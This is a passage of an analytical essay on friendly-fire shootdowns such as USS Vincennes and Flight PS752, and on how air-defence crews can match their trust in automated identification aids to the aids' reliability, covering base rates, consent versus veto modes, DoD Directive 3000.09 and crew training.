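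It is less clear that more time would have changed the outcome. Associated Press' *2 US Navy pilots shot down over Red Sea* (2024) noted just after the incident that Houthi fire had left sailors only seconds to decide in the past. But the false belief about IFF dated from before the jets appeared, and a few extra seconds would have corrected it only if somebody had used them to check. The best evidence for this is that nearly five minutes passed without a cease-fire order, even though somebody had by then said outright that the targets were friendly. According to TWZ, people did call for a cease-fire, but others ignored or did not hear them.

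### USS Vincennes, 1988: correct data and a wrong report

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry. Because the ship's computers had recorded their data, his team could compare what the system had shown with what the crew had said.

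| | What the ship's system recorded | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Height | A steady climb, to about 12,000 feet when the missiles left | The aircraft was descending towards the ship |
| IFF reply | A code for civil air traffic | A military code that the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Type | Not something the radar could tell | An F-14 |

The airliner took off at about 09:47 by the ship's clock, and the ship's radar picked it up almost at once, about 47 nautical miles away. Both civil and military aircraft used the airport, and the crew knew that Iran had moved F-14s there. Soon afterwards, an operator reported the military code. The inquiry's most likely explanation was that he had left his IFF equipment set to challenge aircraft at the airport after the airliner had moved on, and had received a reply from a military aircraft there.

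The ship sent radio warnings from about 09:49. Some went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive, and the pilots did not respond to the others. An officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged him. But at about 09:51 another crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending, and the captain fired at 09:54. The inquiry calculated that he had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to engage.

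The airliner climbed at an average of about 1,700 feet a minute, gaining some 6,000 feet in those 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Anyone who had written down its height and compared it with the height a minute later would therefore have seen that it was climbing. The displays showed only the current height and did not make this comparison for the crew.

The crew expected an attack, and once somebody had reported an F-14, some of them unconsciously distorted later information to fit. Fogarty's report calls this "scenario fulfillment". In the laboratory, advice can anchor people's judgement in much the same way, though in this case it came from a colleague.

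Later analysts have suggested a more mechanical cause for the reported descent, a change in the airliner's track number. Vincennes first gave the airliner one number, and the system then replaced it with another that the nearby frigate USS Sides had assigned. The old number went to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anybody who looked up the old number would have received correct data about the wrong aircraft. If this is what happened, the system made correct data easy to misread, which makes the inquiry's conclusion that Aegis worked as designed less reassuring.

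The Navy's inquiry also judged that if the captain had relied only on the system's data, he might not have fired. Trusting the machine more, and the crew's spoken reports less, could therefore have saved the airliner. This is the reverse of the Patriot case, and a general instruction to trust automation less would not have made Vincennes safer.

A better aid would very probably have helped too, and a simple one might have been enough. The later TADMUS display included a height plot, which would have made an airliner's climb hard to miss. The captain of USS Sides watched the same aircraft during the same few minutes and concluded that it was no threat. His ship was farther away and was not in the gun battle, which suggests that workload and expectation contributed more to the mistake than lack of time did. Another minute would still have given the crew more evidence of a climb, although they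 had already missed several minutes of it.

### Flight PS752, 2020: a misaligned radar and no answer from command

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences prepared for American retaliation. The authorities let airliners keep using Tehran's airport. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off for Kyiv at about 06:12. Roughly two and a half minutes later, a Revolutionary Guards unit fired the first of two missiles at it, and all 176 people aboard died.

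The unit had a Tor-M1, a short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle. Iran denied for three days that it had shot the aircraft down. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, then said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his commanders because communications were down, and had ten seconds to decide.

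Iran's civil aviation investigators gave a fuller explanation in their final report of March 2021. The crew had moved the vehicle during the night and had not realigned it properly, which left an error of more than 100 degrees in the directions the radar showed. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be flying towards Tehran from the south-west. The operator reported the target, but the message did not reach the command centre, and he then fired without the approval his orders required.

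The investigators' timings do not fit well with the general's figure of ten seconds. They found that about 45 seconds passed between detection and the first launch, and that the second missile followed half a minute after the first. The operator may have had only ten seconds to decide after he failed to get an answer, but he had longer to look at the target. He had time to see that it was gaining height, which is odd for a cruise missile about to strike.

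Canada, which lost many citizens and residents in the crash, set up its own forensic team, which reported in June 2021. The team found no evidence that senior officials had planned the shootdown and thought the operator had probably decided to fire by himself. It agrees with Iran on these points but not on who was responsible. Iran's account focuses on one crew's mistakes, while the Canadian team blamed the civil and military authorities who had kept the airspace open, put missile units near a busy airport and failed to control them adequately. The team also found that Iran had not explained why the misalignment happened or why the operator broke his orders.

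The Canadian team had no access to the crash site, the missile unit or the witnesses. It worked from intelligence, public material and what Iran had disclosed, so its finding about the operator, which agrees with Iran's, is only partly independent. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check the misalignment.

If the misalignment account is true, less trust in the radar's directions would have helped. The operator had a reason to doubt them, because airliners were leaving a known runway on known routes and would have appeared in the wrong place on his screen. A better aid could have made that comparison for him or shown the position that the airliner was broadcasting. More time might have let his message get through. The surest measure would have been for the authorities to close the airspace, which would have kept airliners away without relying on the operator's judgement.

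### Kuwait, 2026: friendly fire with no known fault in an aid

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during a day of Iranian attacks with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six people aboard ejected safely. US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake and that Kuwait had acknowledged it.

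*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that people familiar with the matter believed at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. This differs from what "air defences" suggests, which is a missile battery on the ground whose software might have been at fault. Equipment could still have misled the fighter pilot, who would have had a radar and perhaps IFF, and somebody on the ground may have directed him to the targets. No official finding has shown that equipment misled him or that a decision aid recommended the shots.

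Three days after the losses, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) connected them with the American dispute over fully automated weapons. Concern about automation may be justified on other grounds, but this incident does not yet support it. People shot down their own side's aircraft long before they had decision aids, and an attack with many kinds of threat in the air at once is enough to explain how a pilot might do so.

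It is therefore too early to answer the questions about time, aids and trust for Kuwait. An investigator would first have to establish who fired, what the shooter's equipment showed about the three jets, and whether anyone had told the shooter they were there. The case of a US F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 is even less settled. Central Command was still investigating the next day whether friendly fire was the cause, according to a New York Times report relayed in Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026).

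### Why accidents are weak evidence about trust

Investigators know the outcome, so they can pick out the one cue that was right from the dozens the crew faced, and the correct decision then looks easier than it was. Hawley accuses the Army of this in the F/A-18 case. The board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director on the grounds that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias.

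The finding against Gettysburg's captain raises the same problem. Investigators judged his decision against the "totality of information available" to him, and by that standard it was plainly wrong. But some people did not pass on information they had, and a captain can act only on what he has taken in. The standard makes sense for deciding what the ship as a whole should have known, but it is a poor guide to what another captain would have done in his place.

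Hindsight also distorts answers to "what if" questions. Engineers know the Patriot software's rules and the Tornado's path, so the claim that the software would probably have reclassified the jet is fairly solid. It is only a guess that the captain of the Vincennes would have believed a better altitude display, because he had already heard and set aside the suggestion that the aircraft was a commercial flight.

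Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. The Army board's reports on the Patriot losses are classified, and so is the full Defense Science Board study. The Navy blacked out large parts of the Gettysburg investigation, including its account of who was punished. A senior officer told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world". Admiral William Crowe, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time of the Vincennes shootdown, did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the ship had been inside Iranian waters. Investigators also often work for the organisation they are investigating, which may find it easier to blame a crew than a design or a policy.

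The number of engagements is also very small. If the 11 Patriot engagements of 2003 were a random sample from a long series under the same conditions, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 18 per cent fratricide rate would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. They were not, so the real uncertainty is greater. Near misses could add to the evidence, since they can involve much the same error as a hit, but they attract less attention. In February 2024, for example, a German warship fired on an American MQ-9 drone by mistake, but a technical fault kept the missiles from reaching it, according to Business Insider.

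The main gap in the evidence is the lack of a public count of engagements that went right. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times by the time of the Gettysburg incident, according to a chart in the investigation described by Air Force Times. To judge how well crews knew when to trust their equipment, a researcher would need to know how often it labelled a track correctly, how often the crew accepted the label, and how often the crew rightly or wrongly overruled it. The Navy has not published such a record, and neither has the Army for Patriot.

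Friendly-fire inquiries can make mistrust look better than it is. Suppose a system labels 1,000 tracks hostile and is right about 990 of them. A crew that accepts every label fires on ten harmless aircraft. A more sceptical crew rejects half of the wrong labels, but also 3 per cent of the right ones, so it spares five harmless aircraft and lets about 30 real threats through. A friendly-fire inquiry would count five accidents instead of ten, and the 30 threats would appear, if anywhere, in separate reports on missiles that got past the defence.

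## How trust can be kept in line with reliability

How often a "hostile" label is right depends on the proportion of tracks that are hostile, as the example of the 2003 sorties showed, so the same label deserves more trust on some days than on others. Suppose an aid flags 95 per cent of hostile tracks and 2 per cent of harmless ones. If 1 track in 100 is hostile, then out of 10,000 tracks it flags 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its "hostile" label is right in 95 of those 293 cases, or about 32 per cent. In a raid where 9 tracks in 10 are hostile, the label is right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

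| Hostile share of all tracks | A flagged track is hostile | An unflagged track is hostile | All verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 0.005% | 98.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 0.05% | 98.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| 1 in 2 | 97.9% | 4.9% | 96.5% |
| 9 in 10 | 99.8% | 31% | 95.3% |

Overall accuracy hardly changes from row to row, so it does not show the difference. During the raid, the crew should believe nearly every flag but worry about unflagged tracks, since almost a third of those are hostile too.

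A flag from this aid multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 47.5 (95 divided by 2). For a commander to be 99 per cent sure before firing on the flag alone, about two in three tracks must be hostile to begin with.

Staff can work this out before a watch starts, so it uses none of the decision time. The weak point is the estimate of how many tracks are hostile. People aboard USS Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, which made any track still in the air look more dangerous than it was.

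### Evidence or a recommendation

An aid can show evidence, such as a silent transponder and a steady climb, or it can recommend what to do. Crocoll and Coury compared the two in 1990, in a simulated air defence task where participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Both kinds of help were about equally useful when accurate, but wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong evidence. A recommendation leaves a person less to think about, whereas someone who sees wrong evidence still has to decide what it means and may notice that it does not fit the rest.

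In 2007 Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 participants match friendly units with enemy targets in a simulated command post. Reliable automation made their decisions faster. When the aid was right 80 per cent of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended a choice than if it only organised the information. When it was right 60 per cent of the time, its errors reduced accuracy in both cases. Both experiments were laboratory simulations, and 18 people is a small sample, but the results agree.

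Whether people do better with a recommendation or with only the evidence may depend on how often the aid is right. Suppose that people who see a recommendation are right 95 per cent of the time when the aid is right and 40 per cent when it is wrong, while people who see only the evidence are right 90 and 70 per cent of the time. These figures are invented. The recommendation then gives better results overall if the aid is right more than about 86 per cent of the time. On routine tracks, where the aid is right 99 per cent of the time, people are right in 94 cases out of 100 with the recommendation and 90 with only the evidence. On difficult tracks, where the aid is right only 54 per cent of the time, they are right in 70 cases with the recommendation and 81 with only the evidence.

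Evidence also takes longer to read, and an operator cannot get through five cues in the 7 seconds that the supersonic sea-skimmer leaves. An aid could instead show its recommendation and the strongest single cue against it, which might take 4 seconds to read. For an airliner with a dead transponder, that cue would be its climb.

### Telling the crew how reliable the aid is

A crew can adjust its trust only if it knows how often the aid is wrong. In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested the effect of disclosing reliability, using a simulated identification aid for soldiers. Like IFF, the aid could recognise a friend with a working transponder but labelled everybody else "unknown", friendly or not. All 24 participants used it at different levels of reliability, and the researchers told half of them the level. Those participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the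 others did as the reliability changed.

The experiment supports telling crews the aid's reliability figure, but someone has to choose which figure to give. "95 per cent" could describe the share of hostile tracks that the aid catches, and an officer could easily mistake it for the chance that a label is right. The useful figure is how often the label has been right in conditions like those the crew faces, but peacetime exercises may supply few such cases.

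A confidence score may not show how likely advice is to be right. In a naval battle game described in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 13 of 26 players saw a confidence score beside each piece of advice from two AI advisers. The score came from the probability that the software gave to its own chosen move, so it showed how strongly the software preferred that move, which may differ from the chance that the move was good. The analysis pooled players with and without scores, so it gives no evidence that the scores helped.

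The crew also needs to know whether the equipment is working properly, which software can estimate while the system is running. If 20 aircraft on the data link are known friends, and friends normally fail to answer IFF 5 per cent of the time, one silent aircraft is unremarkable. Four or more would be silent by chance in fewer than 2 checks out of 100, provided the failures are independent, and would be a good reason to display "IFF unreliable". Gettysburg's new watch had no such warning, which an officer can read in a second or two and only has to read once.

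Warnings have their own limits. According to Kahn and colleagues, American regulators found that Tesla's driver-assistance software did not keep drivers attentive enough. In December 2023 the company recalled two million cars and sent them an update with more prominent alerts. Drivers received an optional summary but no training, and they could ignore some of the safety features. Regulators opened a new investigation the following April. Soldiers, unlike drivers, are under orders, but they have more to distract them during a raid.

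### When false alarms lead crews to ignore a good aid

Honest disclosure can push trust too low. An officer who learns that two in three "hostile" labels are false may stop looking at them, which human factors researchers call disuse. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found in 1995 that most people respond to alarms roughly as often as the alarms are true, so if a third are true, they respond to about a third.

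That habit would waste most of what the aid in the first table offers. Among 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile, the aid raises about 29 flags, and 9 or 10 of them (32 per cent) are right. A flag is therefore a poor basis for firing but well worth checking. At 15 seconds each, checking every track would take more than four hours, while checking every flag would take a little over seven minutes. A crew that checked only a third of the flags at random would skip six or seven of the missiles that the aid had found.

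One remedy is to split the alert into two levels according to the strength of the evidence. Suppose the aid labels 80 per cent of hostile tracks and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones "probably hostile", and labels the other tracks it flags "check". On the day when 1 track in 100 is hostile, "probably hostile" is right 89 per cent of the time and "check" about 7 per cent. The aid catches no more missiles than before, but the crew can see which tracks need attention first. Raising the threshold for a single alert would also cut false alarms, but the aid would miss more missiles.

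Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that people who saw an automated aid make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it performed better than they did. Explaining why the aid might err increased their trust in it and their reliance on it, including when neither was warranted. Operators therefore need to know the aid's error rate as well as why it errs.

### Consent, exception and switching between them

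Management by consent and management by exception differ most when the crew runs out of time, because the system lets unjudged tracks through under consent but fires at them under exception. Suppose an aid labels 100 tracks hostile and the crew can review only 40 of them, the same share as the lone operator who judged four missiles out of ten. Even if the crew judges all 40 correctly, the management mode alone determines whether the system fires at the other 60.

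| | Missiles let through | Harmless aircraft fired on |
|---|---|---|
| Label right 32% of the time, consent | 19 | 0 |
| Label right 32% of the time, exception | 0 | 41 |
| Label right 99.8% of the time, consent | 60 | 0 |
| Label right 99.8% of the time, exception | 0 | 0.1 |

Management by exception lets the system fire unless an operator stops it. If firing on a harmless aircraft is again ten times as bad as letting a missile through, this does less harm than requiring an operator's approval only when the system's missile label is right more than about 91 per cent of the time. A lack of time alone therefore does not justify it.

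Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, prefer requiring the operator's consent because it keeps the operator involved, and would make an exception only when there is almost no time. They want the interface to show the steps behind a decision and to have the operator criticise the plan or try alternatives. Both worked for Monterey Technologies, an engineering company, and their essay proposes experiments but reports none. Following their advice also takes time. Answering even one question before approving, such as whether the aircraft is climbing, takes an operator about 3 seconds.

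The serious objection to requiring an officer's consent is that approval given in a few seconds may be a formality. Commanders can test this by planting wrong labels in an exercise and comparing how often officers approve right and wrong ones. If officers approve 98 per cent of the right labels and 95 per cent of the wrong ones, waiting for their approval delays firing and prevents very few mistakes. If they approve 98 per cent of the right labels but only 50 per cent of the wrong ones, waiting for their approval halves the number of wrongful shots.

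A right to stop the system can be just as nominal. If the software fires at the supersonic sea-skimmer at the last useful moment, and the operator can abort the interceptor in flight, as on Patriot, the operator has 7 seconds before launch and 5 during the flight. That total of 12 seconds is less than the 15 needed for one judgement. Against the subsonic missile the operator has 74 seconds, so supervision is realistic as long as few tracks arrive together.

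One compromise is to switch modes according to the time available. The system could require consent for any track that leaves more than 15 seconds and, below that, act unless the operator vetoes it. This works better track by track than for a whole battery, because a battery-wide switch made for one missile also removes the consent requirement that protects every aircraft nearby. Switching also risks confusion about which mode is on, as in the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, so any switch needs a clear signal, which operators need time to notice.

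Cowen and Williams propose that failing automation warn the operator early and hand back control gradually, which they call graceful degradation. This suits a fault that develops over minutes, such as a drifting sensor, but in a 7-second engagement it has the same drawback as Johnson's proposal that software hand back control when it is unsure.

### Deciding before the attack

Kahn and colleagues list the American controls that people set before an attack: rules of engagement, criteria for firing in self-defence, airspace control orders and weapon control status. The last of these sets what happens to a track that the crew cannot identify:

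- under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order
- under "weapons tight", they fire only at tracks they have identified as hostile
- under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly

The choice between "tight" and "free" depends largely on what share of unidentified contacts is expected to be hostile. "Free" makes sense if nearly all of them are, but is reckless if airliners are still flying.

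A safe corridor works by dividing the sky into areas with different base rates of hostile tracks. Suppose 1 track in 1,000 is hostile inside the corridor and 1 in 5 outside it. The aid's "hostile" label is then right less than 5 per cent of the time inside and about 92 per cent of the time outside. The aid itself is no more accurate, but the crew knows where to trust the label. These figures no longer hold once the enemy sends anything through the corridor.

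Commanders can also limit what the system may engage automatically. A limit based on something the radar measures, such as a speed that no airliner can reach, is safer than one based on a label, because it does not depend on the software recognising the object. Such a limit would not stop the system from firing at a false track, which can appear to fly at any speed, but requiring a second sensor to confirm the track would help. If confirmation took 4 seconds, an automatic system would still have 3 of its 7 seconds left, whereas a person would have almost none.

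Rules made in advance go out of date, and nobody can revise them during an engagement. The controls that Kahn and colleagues list were in place in 2003, but Patriot units still shot down two friendly aircraft.

### What the American directive allows

The main American policy on such limits is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most such systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

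The directive exempts some defensive systems from that review. An operator must supervise the system, and it must target equipment rather than people. It must also be used for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" on an installation with personnel or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard. The weapon can be in a different place from what it defends if the two are networked. A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles on operations.

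An automatic mode against incoming missiles fits this description closely. A crewed aircraft is harder to classify because it is equipment with people in it, and the policy section does not specify how to treat one.

The exemption removes only the senior review. Officials must still record why it applies, and the system must still pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Its interface must clearly show what the operator has to do, what the system will do by itself and what state it is in. These duties match the measures on display and disclosure fairly well. But the policy section sets no minimum time for the operator to step in, and supervision is weakest in time-critical and saturation attacks. The exemption is defensible because a crew under such an attack may have no other way to survive, but it is not evidence that an operator with 7 seconds can supervise.

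Systems that can fire only with a person's approval are exempt too, so senior officials may never review an aid that gives an officer a wrong label to approve. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive should also cover the software that chooses targets and directs weapons. That could include the networks that connect radars and launchers, which now perform many of these tasks.

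According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the text within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that people routinely confuse terms such as "operator-supervised" and "semi-autonomous". It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. News coverage up to early December does not seem to mention a new text, but the department does not always announce its changes.

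In April 2026, the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine without publishing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a chapter in which AI is expected to initiate actions while people monitor them. This would be a move from requiring human consent towards letting the system act unless a person intervenes. However, the doctrine covers targeting in general, and air defence has had automatic modes for decades. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

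The rules work only if programmes follow them. The directive calls for monitoring to catch changes in a system or its surroundings that require new tests. Without monitoring, the reliability figure that a crew receives slowly becomes wrong. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after fielding, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

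### Training crews on failures

Training uses none of the decision time and can free some of it. If practice cuts the time for each judgement from 15 seconds to 10, an operator facing ten subsonic missiles can judge six of them, rather than four, in 69 seconds.

*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) describes how Patriot crews could learn to supervise the software. Crews would first practise ordinary engagements until they could handle them reliably, then face ambiguous ones, including situations nobody had briefed them on. Rehearsing the accidents of 2003 would not be enough, because the next failure will probably look different. The aim is a crew that expects the software to be right most of the time and can recognise when it may not be.

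By this standard, the Army certified Patriot crews too early. Crews qualified by passing Table VIII, a set of graded exercises that completed only the intermediate stage of one battalion's twelve-table programme. Some of the specialists the researchers interviewed compared this qualification to a learner's permit. Hawley and Mares wanted evaluators to grade the whole job in realistic scenarios, and instructors to explain after each scenario why a decision was wrong.

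Scenario training takes a lot of time and work. A scenario loses its value after a crew has used it about three times, because they start to recognise it, so a crew that trains once a week needs about 18 new ones a year. Hawley and Mares also cite a rule of thumb from the psychologist Donald Norman that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. A soldier who moved to another post after three years would therefore have been an expert for only one year.

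The report draws on general research and on the Navy's experience after the Vincennes shootdown. It does not measure crews before and after the new training. In 2005 and 2006, the researchers watched a unit training under the old approach prepare to test software written largely to fix the problems of 2003. The unit completed its training events but did not meet its performance objectives.

Some experimental evidence supports exposing operators to automation failures during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process-control system. Those who had experienced its rare failures during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards, but the training did not remove the risk of accepting wrong advice.

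Trainers, like researchers, have too few errors to work with. If an aid is wrong on 1 track in 100, a trainee who handles 200 tracks has a 13 per cent chance of seeing no error at all. Planting 20 errors among those tracks solves that problem but makes the aid wrong a tenth of the time, so the trainee may finish training with too little trust in it. Trainers should also tell trainees the real error rate.

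Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and Aegis, which can do much the same things automatically, and show how much depends on the organisation using them. Army guidance of 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, by hand if they chose, even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army tended to rely on the machine and the Navy on its people, and that both approaches risk accidents.

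This comparison of ships and batteries cannot show which approach is safer, because ships have more people and face different threats. The most useful recommendation is that operators should have to qualify, and requalify where appropriate when the system changes. An operator who learned to trust an old version of the software has no good reason to trust the new one as much.

People who know a little about AI may be more likely to over-rely on it than people who know nothing about it. In 2024 Horowitz and Kahn published a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, and the researchers did not assign their experience at random. If the pattern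 holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make cautious operators overconfident.

People also learn the wrong lesson from experience if they cannot tell what went wrong. In Parakh and Feigh's naval game, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send on attack, and another recommended how many to keep for defence. Players had 30 seconds for each decision and saw the result only at the end of the game, which lasted up to seven minutes. The timing of the defence affected the score most, yet after a bad game many players delayed their attacks and did not change their defence. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser, though some may have just become more cautious.

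After an exercise, a Patriot crew may not know whether a wrong shot began with a radar fault, a bad label, a missing IFF reply or a misheard order. Unless the instructors replay the recorded data and show the cause, the crew may stop trusting a part of the system that worked.
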